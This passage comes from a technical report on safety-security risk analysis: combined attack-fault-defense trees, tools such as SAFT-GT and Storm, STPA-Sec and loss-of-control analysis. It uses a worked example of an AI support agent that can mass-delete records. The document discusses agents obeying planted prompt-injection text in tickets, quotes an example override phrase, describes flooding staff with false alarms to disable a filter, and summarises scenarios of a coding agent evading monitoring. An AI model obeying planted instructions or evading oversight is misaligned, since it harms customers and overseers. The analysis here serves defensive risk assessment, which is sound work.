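|---|---|
| All | 0.11% |
| One third | 0.35% |
| 10% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 6.5% |
| 3% | The control never pays |

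Below a share of about 3.5 per cent, the second key does more harm than good even in months with a successful attack, because a missing key is more likely than sabotage to cause the loss of the records. The company therefore needs to ask its experts how often an attack would succeed and whether such an attacker would target the backup. It can measure the rise in F3 without their help by asking both keyholders to take part in regular practice restores.

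If the company has promised a regulator or a customer a limit on accidental losses, it may have to reject a control that raises them by 60 per cent, even if the control reduces attacks enough to lower the total.

### Trees that include defences

An attack-fault-defense tree represents controls in the diagram itself. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025), which adds a language for querying such trees, explains that they are needed because attack-fault trees contain no defences and attack-defence trees contain no accidental failures.

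The new form adds an inhibition gate and a leaf for each defence. The gate lets event A through unless trigger B is active, written ¬B·A. The trigger can be a defence that stops an attack, or a failure or attack that disables a defence. A voting gate, which needs at least k of its n inputs, can represent a rule such as "any two of three keys".

The analyst calculates a list of cut sets for every combination of defences, so two defences give four lists to compare and ten give 1,024. Switching on a defence can add cut sets as well as remove them, because the inhibition gate contains a NOT.

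Soltani and colleagues used such a tree to analyse Gridshield, a last-resort protection against overloading the power grid when many electric cars charge at once. A sending unit measures the load on a critical part of the grid. If the load is too high, the unit sends a signal over a local radio network to receivers in the chargers, which then reduce their power. The tree's top event is an overload. The tree also includes the charging stations' ordinary load management system and two defences that the analyst can switch on: Gridshield and basic checks on sensor readings.

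They counted single points of failure, which are cut sets with only one event, for a system with four receivers of which three must fail:

| Active defences | Single points of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Sensor checks | 9 |
| Gridshield | 5, of which 4 are new |
| Both | 3, all new |

The sensor checks remove none of the original cut sets, but they add a required failure to three of them, so each of those three now needs two events to cause an overload. Gridshield removes most of the original single points of failure but introduces new ones. With both defences active, a software bug, an event labelled HE2 (apparently a human error) or an insider attack can still cause an overload on its own, and none of these would threaten the grid without Gridshield.

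Gridshield also adds 108 cut sets of three or four events, in which its receivers interfere wrongly. Soltani and colleagues consider these failures very unlikely because each needs so many events. That is doubtful for some of the cut sets, because one cause can produce three of the required events at once. As they note elsewhere, a sending unit that cannot transmit leaves every receiver without commands.

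The number of cut sets is a poor measure of a defence. Requiring more receivers to fail before an overload occurs makes the system safer, but with many receivers it can also increase the number of cut sets, because there are more ways to choose which receivers fail. Soltani and colleagues therefore also rate each cut set. Experts rate the probability of every failure and the effort of every attack step as low, medium or high. A cut set takes the probability of its least likely failure and the effort of its hardest attack step. Soltani and colleagues keep the ratings qualitative because numbers without data would give a misleading sense of certainty.

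Gridshield's effect is mixed by this measure. It removes three high-probability cut sets that need no attacker, but adds one that needs little effort from an attacker and no accidental failure. The sensor checks reduce the probability of that cut set to low, so the defences work better together than Gridshield does alone.

The tree also informed a decision about remote access. If technicians can update Gridshield only on site, the insider attack disappears from the tree and two single points of failure remain. With remote access, all three remain, but updates are much easier to install. The project chose remote access with additional controls and monitoring. Soltani and colleagues present this as a result of the analysis, yet the rejected design does better on cut sets. The tree left out the benefit of faster updates, which the analysts could have included by giving the software bug a lower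 probability in the remote design.

The second case study, from *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, concerns a cloud service that the Argentinian company Ascentio Technologies developed for controlling satellites. The top event is a failure to send commands or receive data correctly and reliably. The study lists 22 cut sets and any defences that remove them. One defence, apparently network segmentation, removes ten of them. Six have no defence, and five of those are single events. Developers can use this list to decide what to protect next.

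One entry shows why analysts should check such lists by hand. According to the study, multi-factor authentication removes the cut set {Pass, Uname, HE}. But HE is also listed as a cut set by itself, with no defence. If HE means the same event in both sets, the longer set is not minimal, and removing it does not make the system safer. Otherwise, the two events need different names.

The satellite study also covers harm from the defences in less detail than the Gridshield study does. Its table lists the cut sets each defence removes but not those it might create, such as one in which an operator loses the second authentication factor and cannot send an urgent command.

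### Side effects of controls on AI agents

Whether a security control for an AI agent also helps against accidents depends largely on where it acts. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks and defences by five boundaries. Three separate the agent from its user, its tools and other agents, one separates its decisions from their execution, and one separates the whole system from its environment. Jing, Hu and colleagues consider agents safer when the system's structure enforces these boundaries than when the agent only has prompt instructions to respect them.

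A filter at the boundary with the user is meant to stop customer text from acting as an instruction. In the support agent's tree, this reduces A2 (the agent obeys planted text) but does nothing about misread tickets. A check at the execution boundary can delay or block a command before it reaches the database, whether the command came from a mistake or an attack, so it can reduce F1, F2 and A2 together.

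The ratings by Van hamme and colleagues somewhat support this, since read-only access to the database halved the score for an accidental mass cancellation. However, isolation has to block the path that leads to the harm. Their assistant could still leak data by email when its commands had no network access.

Such a control often keeps an agent from finishing its work, as Ma and colleagues found when they blocked unprotected operations without telling the agent what it could do instead. A company that tests only whether a control blocks dangerous commands would miss this problem.

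A control can also block legitimate requests. A checker that wrongly rejected requests as often as the three strictest code reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions* would stop about half of the deletions that customers are entitled to. Staff who have to release hundreds of valid requests by hand may start approving everything, and the checker would then no longer protect against invalid ones.

Even a much better filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the company receives 10,000 clean tickets and five hostile ones in a month. A filter that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean tickets raises 104 alarms, of which 100 are false. The false alarms may also be concentrated among urgent tickets. If a thief is using a customer's account, the customer might write "ignore my earlier message and delete this account immediately", which closely resembles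 a planted instruction.

Attackers can trigger false alarms. If the company suspends the agent after every alarm, one obviously suspicious ticket halts the support desk. If staff review each alarm, an attacker can fill their queue with harmless tickets that contain suspicious phrases. Jing and colleagues describe CORBA, a related attack on groups of agents in which one malicious pattern spreads from agent to agent and stops them from cooperating usefully.

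A halted support desk doesn't lose any records, so this harm belongs under a second top event. But it can also affect the first tree. If staff get tired of the alarms and switch the filter off, A2 goes back to its original value. The attacker has then disabled the filter without finding a weakness in it, so the causes of "The filter is off" must include an attack step.

A filter that deletes suspicious sentences from tickets before the agent reads them can directly increase accidents. If it removes "but keep the business account" from a customer's request, the agent may delete too much. Suppose the filter lowers A2 from 0.10 to 0.02 but raises F1 from 0.02 to 0.03. The risk from accidents alone rises by a third, to about 0.0020 a month, but the total risk under independence still falls from 0.0035 to 0.0027.

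Assuming independence, the filter lowers the total as long as F1 stays below a break-even point of about 0.044, slightly more than twice its original value. The company can check whether it does by giving the agent the same set of genuine deletion requests with and without the filter and counting the wrong deletions. The usual prompt-injection test would not reveal the problem, because it measures only how often the agent obeys an attacker.

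## Generating, computing and updating the tree with software

The company has to recalculate the tree for each control it compares, and repeat this whenever the agent changes. The work takes a few minutes by hand for a tree with seven leaves, but a tree with hundreds of leaves needs software.

### From cut sets to decision diagrams

Software can find minimal cut sets as an analyst does, by multiplying out the gates, but the list can become very long. If an AND gate joins ten OR gates with five causes each, the tree has 50 leaves but 5¹⁰ (nearly ten million) cut sets.

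Calculating an exact probability from the list is even harder, because adding up the probabilities of the cut sets counts a month more than once if several cut sets occur in it. To correct this, a program has to subtract the overlap of every pair of sets, add back the overlap of every three, and so on. This calculation has 63 terms for six cut sets and more than a billion for 30.

A binary decision diagram avoids the list. It branches on one leaf at a time, in a fixed order, until the outcome is certain. Where two branches depend on the same remaining leaves in the same way, the program merges them. For the support agent, the diagram starts at P, in the bottom row, and the program calculates the last column from the top row down:

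| Leaf | If it happens | If it doesn't | Chance of loss from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | Loss | No loss | 0.0100 |
| F3 | Loss | Go to A3 | 0.0595 |
| A2 | Go to F3 | No loss | 0.0060 |
| A1 | Go to A2 | No loss | 0.0018 |
| F2 | Go to F3 | Go to A1 | 0.0024 |
| F1 | Go to F3 | Go to F2 | 0.0035 |
| P | Go to F1 | No loss | 0.0035 |

For example, the value for F3 is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01. Three leaves lead to F3, but the program calculates the backup half of the tree only once.

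The diagram also gives exact results when branches share a node, as long as the leaves are independent. Suppose the analysts add the database change that causes both a mass deletion and a failed restore, with a probability of 0.002. A program that works upwards gate by gate treats the change as two separate events and still gives 0.0035. The decision diagram branches on the change once and gives the correct result, 0.0053.

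The size of the diagram depends on the order of the leaves. Suppose a company has ten databases and loses data if any of them suffers both a deletion and a backup failure. The diagram has 20 branching points if the program takes the databases one at a time, but 2,046 if it takes all ten deletions before the backup failures. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021), diagrams for fault trees and attack trees are often small, but for some logical functions they grow exponentially whatever the order.

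Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg uses the same kind of diagram to calculate an attacker's best strategies. The branch followed at a failure leaf is random, while at an attack leaf the attacker chooses it and pays the cost of the step. This makes the diagram a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices mixed with chance. Listing every strategy would soon become impractical, because his example with two components already has 256 strategies if the attacker can see which components have failed.

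In this model, a step always succeeds if the attacker pays for it. To model a step that might fail, the analyst joins the paid step to a chance leaf whose outcome the attacker can't know in advance. For the support agent, sending the ticket would be the paid step and A2 would be the chance leaf.

### Trees that depend on time

Ordinary decision diagrams don't represent time, so a tree with dynamic gates needs simulation or model checking. Simulation works with almost any gate and any distribution of times, but it only gives estimates. If the probability of loss is 0.0035, 10,000 simulated months will contain about 35 losses, give or take 12. The company would need roughly 165,000 simulated months for each version to reliably distinguish that probability from the 0.0031 of the backup with three keys.

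Probabilistic model checkers such as Storm calculate the result instead of sampling it. Storm can turn the tree into a Markov chain, which lists the system's possible states and the rates at which it moves between them. The results don't vary from run to run, but the time to each event must be exponentially distributed, and the number of states can double with each added leaf. Twenty leaves can produce more than a million states. The number grows more slowly if most gates are OR gates, because one event then often determines the outcome and the program can ignore the rest.

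Some methods avoid the problem by handling only simpler trees. *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees*, for example, covers only trees without shared gates or leaves. This would exclude any tree with the shared database change.

### SAFT-GT

Pekaric and colleagues developed SAFT-GT, a set of programs that generates much of a combined tree and recalculates it while the system runs. It addresses a mismatch that Groner, Witte and colleagues describe in *Model-based Generation of Attack-Fault Trees* (2023). Safety experts draw fault trees in terms of components and messages, whereas public databases list vulnerabilities in particular software packages. An expert joining the two by hand would have to know which packages each component uses.

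The process has six steps:

1. The software records which components of the running system send data to which others, because an attacker who controls one component can mislead those that rely on its data.
2. It checks which files each component has open and works out which software libraries the component uses, and in which versions.
3. It searches public databases for known vulnerabilities in those libraries and builds small attack trees from the results.
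4. A safety expert draws a fault tree by hand and adds "attack events" where an attacker could cause a failure. Each attack event names the target and describes the required damage in the notation of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to describe severity. For a flooding attack that makes a drone lose messages, the vulnerability must have a high impact on availability, while its impact on confidentiality and integrity doesn't matter.
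5. The software replaces each attack event with the attack trees that fit its target and severity description, and joins alternatives with an OR gate. Where the fault tree is much less detailed than the attack trees, it first inserts a prepared fragment, for example one in which corrupting any component corrupts the whole platform.
6. Storm calculates the mean time until the top event happens.

For the last step, SAFT-GT needs a rate for each attack. It takes a published score for how likely attackers are to exploit the vulnerability and assumes that the probability of a successful attack reaches that score after 30 days:

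λ = −ln(1 − score) / 30 days.

A score of 0.10 gives a rate of about 0.0035 per day, or a mean of 285 days until a successful attack. However, Pekaric and colleagues describe the score as the probability of exploitation within 12 months of disclosure. If they are right, the formula overstates the rate of attacks relative to accidents by a factor of about 12.

Pekaric and colleagues advise users to look at how the mean time changes, not at its absolute value. A shorter time means a higher risk, although one sentence in the paper states the reverse. Looking only at changes doesn't fully solve the problem with the rate. If attacks carry too much weight, SAFT-GT could favor a configuration that has fewer known vulnerabilities but more accidents.

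SAFT-GT repeats only the steps affected by a change. If components start exchanging data differently, it repeats every step. After a software update, it can keep the map of data flows and start from the libraries. When the vulnerability database changes, which may happen daily, it can start by generating new attack trees.

### The drone and the seven experts

Pekaric and colleagues tested SAFT-GT in their laboratory on a drone controlled by 21 software components. They drew three fault trees by hand. The largest, for injury to a person, had 33 nodes. SAFT-GT found 265 software dependencies on the control computer and 77 known vulnerabilities relevant to the hazards. The injury tree grew to 1,845 nodes.

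A full run took about 15 minutes, including nine minutes to generate the attack trees and nearly five to find the dependencies. For the injury tree, merging took 22 seconds, and the conversion and calculation in Storm took under four seconds.

The merged tree is large partly because of how SAFT-GT searches for vulnerabilities. When it can't match a package to an official product name, it searches for the package's name in the text of vulnerability descriptions, which produces more false matches. Judging by the paper's figures, 32 of the 77 vulnerabilities came from this search. Pekaric and colleagues left them in to show that their software could handle large trees, even unrealistic ones. An analyst would have to check these vulnerabilities before using the tree.

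They also presented SAFT-GT to seven researchers at a two-hour workshop. All seven had at least three years of experience in safety modelling, but some had only about one year in security. No one gave a negative rating:

| Question | Very positive | Positive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the overall approach applicable? | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Are the data-flow and deployment models relevant? | 1 | 5 | 1 |
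| Is generating attack trees from known vulnerabilities relevant? | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Is combining the trees relevant in practice? | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Is the overall approach relevant? | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The experts' ratings support the relevance of SAFT-GT but not its usability, although the paper's abstract says their feedback underscores both in real-world scenarios. None of the seven experts had used the software. Six were neutral on whether the approach is applicable, though they answered before hearing how it combines trees. Five were also neutral on the combination itself, which is the main purpose of SAFT-GT.

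One expert was sceptical of calculated figures because many successful attacks go unrecorded. Another asked whether a component without known vulnerabilities would get an attack tree. The second objection matters even more for the support agent. SAFT-GT could find an outdated library in the ticket filter, but the agent's tendency to follow instructions in planted text would probably have no matching database entry, because it is not a flaw in one version of a library. A2 would then stay empty unless an analyst filled it in.

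### Asking questions of a tree

Once a tree has hundreds of nodes, analysts need a way to query part of it without reading the whole diagram. *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2024) proposes a language for this, using a water supply network as the example. Analysts can combine cost and probability in a query, for instance to check whether an attack costing at most 30 could raise the chance of a water quality failure to 0.12 or more.

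*Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* extends the idea to trees that include defences. Analysts can ask whether an outcome follows in a particular scenario, in all scenarios or in at least one, and which minimal combinations of events lead to it. They write each query in a simple template that puts the assumptions first.

Suppose the company discovers that its backup has stopped working and wants to know what could now destroy the records. With "Loss" for the top event, the query is:

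```
assume:
  set P = 1; set F3 = 1
computeall:
  MRS(Loss)
```

The minimal risk scenarios (MRS) are {F1}, {F2} and {A1, A2}. Until the backup works again, either kind of mistake is enough by itself, and so is one planted instruction that the agent obeys. A3 doesn't appear because an attacker no longer needs to destroy the backup.

Templates don't prevent mistakes in wording. In one of the paper's examples, the formula requires the top event to happen while a defence is active, but the template version requires the top event not to happen. The language does not yet support numerical queries, and the paper leaves software for the language to future work. An analyst can already get the same answer from a cut set program by fixing the values of P and F3.

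### A shared format for cars

A carmaker buys components from many suppliers, and each supplier knows best how its own part can fail. The Open Dependability Exchange (ODE) format lets companies exchange designs and safety analyses in a machine-readable form. It already supported fault trees, but their leaves could not represent attacks.

*Integrating Attack-Fault Trees in the ODE Metamodel to Support Safety and Security* (Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining an attack as a type of failure, so that it can appear anywhere in a tree that a failure can. An attack also has its own data fields, such as cost, time and difficulty, and analysts can break it down into smaller attacks. Other additions bring the metamodel closer to ISO 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard.

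Grechi and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that brakes for no reason and is hit from behind. The causes include a blurred camera image, malicious software installed through the USB port, and a malicious update sent over the network. The tree treats a camera fault as sufficient to cause the collision, although the car's laser sensors could act as a backup. They left this safeguard out for lack of space, so the example illustrates the format but is not a realistic analysis.

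If attacks are defined as failures, existing fault tree software needs few changes. But a program that ignores the label marking an event as an attack will treat an attacker's choice as a random breakdown. A company that received part of a tree in this format from its model supplier would have to check that its software preserves the labels.

### Language models as tree builders

Language models can draft attack trees from a system's code. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi et al., 2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services that does this with several AI agents. One agent reads the code and describes the application, another lists threats, and others draw one attack tree per threat. The system then matches each attack step to techniques in a public catalogue and suggests countermeasures.

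In a test on seven applications, ThreatForest found an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. Its threats, trees and countermeasures scored between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 29 per cent of its matches to catalogued techniques were defensible. When Leo and colleagues gave the whole job to the same language model in a single request, 63 per cent of the matches were defensible, so the weak point was ThreatForest's separate text-matching component, not the model. The threats, trees and countermeasures from the single request were also as good or better, but ThreatForest covered more threats and structured its trees more uniformly.

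Language models did most of the scoring. A further check could only lower scores, and human experts reviewed them. Leo and colleagues report strong agreement among the raters, but language models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

*JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models use a finished fault tree. The model receives a tree and questions a simulated user to find every fault. The user answers vaguely and, partway through, corrects an earlier statement.

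| Model | All cases solved | 1–2 faults | 5 or more faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 70.5% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 65.6% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 56.6% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.4% | 55.7% | 31.0% |

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Most of the 2025 models' errors were in planning, such as repeating a question the user had already answered. Misreading the tree's structure accounted for 11 to 16 per cent of the errors these four models made. DeepSeek-V3.2 was more accurate when given the tree as compact nested text than as a list of nodes and connections, which was more than twice as long.

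The benchmark also shows that models can draft fault trees, but it doesn't show how well. Experts drew three of its 126 trees, and models drafted the rest from these examples. Experts then reviewed the drafts, but Wang and colleagues don't say how much the reviewers had to correct.

None of the tests discussed here measures whether a model can build a correct combined tree, because ThreatForest covers only attacks and JFTA-Bench covers only faults. A company that uses a model for a first draft should therefore have people check every gate. If a model joined A1 and A2 with an OR gate instead of an AND gate, the support agent's calculated monthly risk would rise from 0.0035 to 0.023, and the diagram would still look plausible. ThreatForest pauses three times for human review, but always before it draws the trees.

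People also need to look for missing causes, events listed twice under different names, and wrong labels. They should ask for the source of every probability, because a model can supply a precise number that isn't based on data. The calculation is better left to an ordinary program, which gives the same answer every time.

### What should trigger an update

For an AI agent, at least four kinds of change should trigger an update:

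| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| New model version | Retest every leaf that describes what the agent does |
| New tool | List its failures and attacks, and look for new paths between existing events |
| New permission | Review conditions such as P and what the agent can now damage |
| Newly known attack | Retest A2 with it, and add a leaf if it uses a new route |

Giving the agent a new tool can change the cut sets. Suppose the company lets the agent manage backups. A single planted instruction could then make it delete both the records and the backup, so {P, A1, A2} would become a cut set. Its monthly probability would be 0.03, more than eight times the previous total, even though no existing leaf would have become more likely.

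Replacing the model usually leaves the gates alone but changes some of the values:

| Leaf | Does it change with the model? |
|---|---|
| P: the credential permits mass deletion | No, the database controls this |
| F1: the agent misreads an instruction | Yes |
| F2: an unclear error makes the agent repeat or widen a deletion | Yes |
| F3: the backup fails to restore | No, the backup runs without the agent |
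| A1: planted text reaches the agent | Partly, since the new model may skip attachment scans more or less often |
| A2: the agent obeys the planted text | Yes |
| A3: an attacker destroys the backup | No, as long as the agent has no access to the backup |

The company should retest all the affected leaves, not only A2. Suppose a new model resists planted text better and misreads fewer tickets, but is more persistent after an error. A2 falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and F1 from 0.02 to 0.01, while F2 rises from 0.01 to 0.04. If the leaves are independent, the total risk falls only slightly, from 0.0035 to 0.0033, and the risk from accidents alone rises by two thirds. A company that retested only A2 would calculate the new total as 0.0021.

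A supplier may also change a model without changing its name. If the company can't lock the version it uses, it should run a small set of tests regularly and treat a clear change in the results as a new version. If a second model checks the agent's deletions, the company should also remeasure the share of the agent's mistakes that the checker misses, which can change even if the checker hasn't, because the new agent makes different mistakes.

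## Judging a finished analysis

The people who drew a tree are badly placed to notice its mistakes, however often they update it. A reviewer who had no part in the work can find the most common faults from the diagram, the list of cut sets and the notes beside the leaves:

| Fault | How it shows | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| No mixed cut sets | Every cut set has only failures or only attack steps | Would any of these failures make an attack easier, or the reverse? |
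| OR gates with no stated meaning | No gate carries a "chance" or "choice" label | Does the figure assume that all the events can happen, or that an attacker picks one? |
| A shared node drawn twice | Two leaves describe one account, setting or supplier in different words | If one of these is true, must the other be true as well? |
| An attack probability without an attacker | The leaf has a number but no profile and no count of attempts | Who attacks, how often, and what can they find out first? |
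| Controls shown only as benefits | No control raises a value or adds a cut set | Whom could this control block, and could an attacker trigger it? |
| False precision | Estimates have several digits and no range | Would the decision change anywhere within the range? |
| No date or model version | Nobody can tell which agent the tests measured | What has changed since the tests? |

Some of these signs have a good explanation. If the accidents and attacks share nothing, the tree will have no mixed cut sets, but the analysts should be able to show that they looked for them. A control that appears to do no harm deserves more suspicion. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) gives the example of a firewall that wrongly blocks the system's own messages. A tree that included the firewall only as an obstacle to attackers would omit this fault.

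Analysts can easily introduce false precision by accident, because software prints every digit it computes. The support agent's monthly risk is calculated as 0.0035049, but the ranges for A1 and A2 alone give values from 0.0018 to 0.031. The analysts should report this range and say which decisions hold across all of it.

The table can't reveal a cause that nobody listed. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's criticism that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe. A reviewer can do this by looking for a path through the tree that matches a real incident the analysts did not use. Checking the support agent's tree against the PocketOS deletion exposed a gap.

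### The evidence for combined trees

Researchers have proposed new kinds of combined tree far more often than they have tested them. Kolb and colleagues searched the literature up to 2020 and chose 14 methods from nearly 5,000 search results. None of the 14 had constructs for the interaction between safety and security or offered a new way to measure it. Analysts still calculated familiar quantities, such as the mean time to failure and an attacker's chance of success, but neither measures how much safety a company gives up by adding a security control.

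The published examples were also small:

| Method | Largest example |
|---|---|
| Attack-fault tree | 24 gates |
| Boolean-logic-driven Markov process | 19 gates |
| Bayesian network | 16 nodes |
| Bow-tie with attack trees | 12 controls |
| Failure-attack-countermeasure graph | 9 gates |
| Fault tree with attack trees under its leaves | 8 gates |
| Component fault tree with attack events | 8 components |
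| State/event fault tree | 6 components |

The units differ, so the sizes are only roughly comparable. Kolb and colleagues found the lack of large examples remarkable because many exist for safety and for security separately.

Later work has filled some of these gaps. Attack-fault-defense trees have a gate for defences, and SAFT-GT's drone tree is far larger than any of these examples, though false matches account for part of its size. The experts who rated SAFT-GT had not used it.

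It is still unclear whether a joint analysis works better than two separate ones, and nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment comparing them. Researchers could give the same system to two sets of teams, ask one set for a combined tree and the other for separate trees, and compare the causes they found, the errors they made and the hours they spent.

The most closely related experiments tested other questions. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees with two other methods, but only for safety. Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues found in a controlled experiment that bow-tie diagrams can express security problems as well as safety ones. *Combined Assessment of Software Safety and Security Requirements* evaluates CHASSIS, a joint method based on descriptions of how people use and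 misuse a system, at two suppliers to air-traffic control. The results suggest that the method is easy to use and that treating safety and security together helps. But these were case studies, so they can't show what separate analyses would have found.

Eames and Moffett warned in 1999 that merging safety and security analysis could leave developers with a poorer understanding of the system, prevent a thorough analysis of either subject, and even hide the conflicts it was supposed to resolve. A combined tree with only AND and OR gates does hide these conflicts, because it can't show that a control does harm.

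Combined trees can contain mixed cut sets, which separate trees can't, and in the support agent's example these make up half the risk. That benefit is clear without an experiment, but we would need one to learn whether real teams find mixed cut sets, how often these cut sets matter in real systems, and whether two teams that talk to each other would find them too.

### When every part works as designed

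A more basic objection is that a tree may be the wrong tool. Engineers usually build one by asking what could fail, but harm can also occur when every part works as its designers intended.

Suppose a staff member sees the support agent deleting hundreds of records and stops it. The deletion was legitimate, but the staff member was right to be careful, and the stop button worked. When the agent restarts, it finds the message "operation incomplete", which is true, and retries with a condition that matches far more records.

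Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding such cases. It treats safety as a matter of control: people and software send commands, receive feedback, and must keep the system out of dangerous states. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are the states of the system that could lead to them. For the support agent, a loss is the permanent loss of records, and a hazard is a mass deletion that nobody has approved.
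2. Draw the control structure, with arrows for commands and feedback. Staff control the agent, the agent controls the database, and reports travel back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

The third step uses a fixed set of questions. For the command to stop the agent, they might give:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
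|---|---|
| Staff don't give it | A harmful deletion looks like an ordinary one |
| Staff give it when they shouldn't | They interrupt a legitimate deletion, and the agent retries too broadly |
| Staff give it too late | The alert arrives after the deletion has finished |
| It doesn't go far enough | One copy of the agent stops, and another carries on |

The security version, STPA-Sec, adds attacks at the fourth step. For example, an attacker could fill the staff's queue with false alarms so that the stop command arrives too late. The reason for including attacks, according to *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), is that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so one repair may prevent both. Analysts look for shared nodes in a combined tree for much the same reason.

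Walsh and colleagues tested STPA-Sec in a wargame about a fictional swarm of drones that guards a base. An AI agent directs the drones under one human operator. The defenders used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose protections, and the attackers used a modified form of it with incomplete knowledge of the system. The attackers devised 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21. Three attacks succeeded and seven partly succeeded. The defenders had also missed one hazard, a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

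Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks, but they had no comparison group using another method, so we don't know whether a team with attack trees would have missed more or fewer than 11 attacks. The result does show that a careful analysis of a control structure can miss half of the attacks an opponent thinks of.

### Two studies of a boat

Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018) provide some evidence on what STPA finds. In *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, they applied three joint methods to Revolt, a three-metre model ship that its developers plan to make autonomous. The methods were STPA with STPA-Sec, CHASSIS, and FMVEA, which goes through the components one by one.

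FMVEA mostly found hazards in single components, such as a lost connection. STPA found more hazards that involved several parties, such as an operator setting a course for a dock that has not given permission because other ships are leaving. CHASSIS found hazards in the order of operations. STPA took longer than FMVEA, and drawing the control structure alone took 30 hours.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers tried FMVEA first and STPA second, so they knew the boat better when they started on STPA. They also did not test any tree-based method.

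The follow-up study is more useful for choosing between trees and STPA. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, added five security techniques to STPA-Sec in turn and counted the extra threats that each one revealed:

| Added technique | New threats |
|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram | 5 |
| Misuse cases | 2 |
| Attack tree | 1 |
| Business process diagram | 1 |
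| Diagram of social and technical dependencies | 0 |

STPA-Sec missed several unencrypted connections because they seemed irrelevant to controlling the boat. An analyst could just as easily overlook the support agent's activity log because it doesn't control anything, even though staff need it to restore the right records. The attack tree's one new threat came from a closer look at how somebody could tamper with the Wi-Fi. This fits the view that a tree is better for examining a known danger in detail than for discovering new ones, although a single boat is weak evidence for it.

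The same study reports that analysing security before safety reveals more safety risks than the usual order. But the researchers had already analysed the boat once with safety first, so the second analysis may have found more risks just because it came second.

### Fault trees and loss of control

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) make the objection to trees most directly for AI in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a paper about coding agents. They studied an imaginary company that develops frontier AI and lets an agent change its own code. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt such changes in time to prevent serious harm. They considered fault trees, event trees and bow-ties, and rejected all three.

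Their first reason is that these methods trace harm to the failure of individual parts, so the methods miss dangerous states that arise when the parts interact. The second is that the methods assume a clearly identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

Carlucci and colleagues also decided against calculating probabilities. There is no agreed way to divide loss of control into steps, there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, and tests of what models tend to do are still too immature. These objections are broader than the dispute over attack probabilities because they apply even when there is no attacker.

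Instead they used STPA and two related methods. STPA showed how an order to shut down an agent could come too late, either because the company's approval procedure is slow or because the warning is delayed. The functional resonance analysis method, or FRAM, looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can combine. It produced several more scenarios:

- Staff grant more exceptions, drop monitoring rules that seem useless and review more code in the same time. The same pressure to be productive drives all these changes, so the safeguards weaken together.
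- The company installs a new model while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, and then checks whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

The first reason for rejecting trees is only partly right. A leaf can describe something that isn't broken, such as P in the support agent's tree, a credential that works exactly as the company set it up. A late shutdown fits in a tree too. Suppose the agent needs ten minutes to delete 5,000 records, and the monitor checks for mass deletions every 30 minutes. If the deletion starts at a random moment, there is a two-thirds chance that it finishes before the next check. "The deletion finishes before anyone can stop it" can go under an AND gate with that probability, even though the monitor never fails.

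The objection applies more fairly to how people look for leaves. An engineer who goes through the system asking what might break will probably skip a monitor that runs on schedule.

Gradual change is harder to include in the tree. Suppose that over a year the staff get busier. They test backups less often, so F3 rises from 0.05 to 0.10. Nobody updates the ticket filter, so A2 rises from 0.10 to 0.20. Tickets are worded less carefully, so F1 rises from 0.02 to 0.03. No value has more than doubled, but the monthly risk has tripled, from 0.0035 to 0.011. The tree gives the right answer once somebody supplies the new values, but nothing in it shows that the three would rise together.

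A tree also can't contain a loop, because its arrows never lead back to the same node. Carlucci and colleagues describe a loop in which the agent writes code and tests, the company adds them to its codebase, and the agent then uses that codebase to guide its next task. Any systematic bias in the agent's work gradually becomes part of the standard people use to judge that work. An analyst could draw one pass through this loop as a tree, but not the gradual build-up of bias.

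The alternatives also have limits, which Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. Different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't suit an agent that deliberately evades monitoring. The paper relies on public documents and does not confirm that the scenarios happen in practice. It also does not rank them, so the list would not help a company choose between a better backup and a better filter.

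### Finding scenarios with one method and calculating with another

Touzet and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that companies can adapt the classical methods to advanced AI. They recommend mapping the routes to harm with fault trees or event trees, then calculating the risk with a method that allows for dependence, such as a Bayesian network. They agree that safety is a property of the whole system and that adding up separate failure probabilities is not enough.

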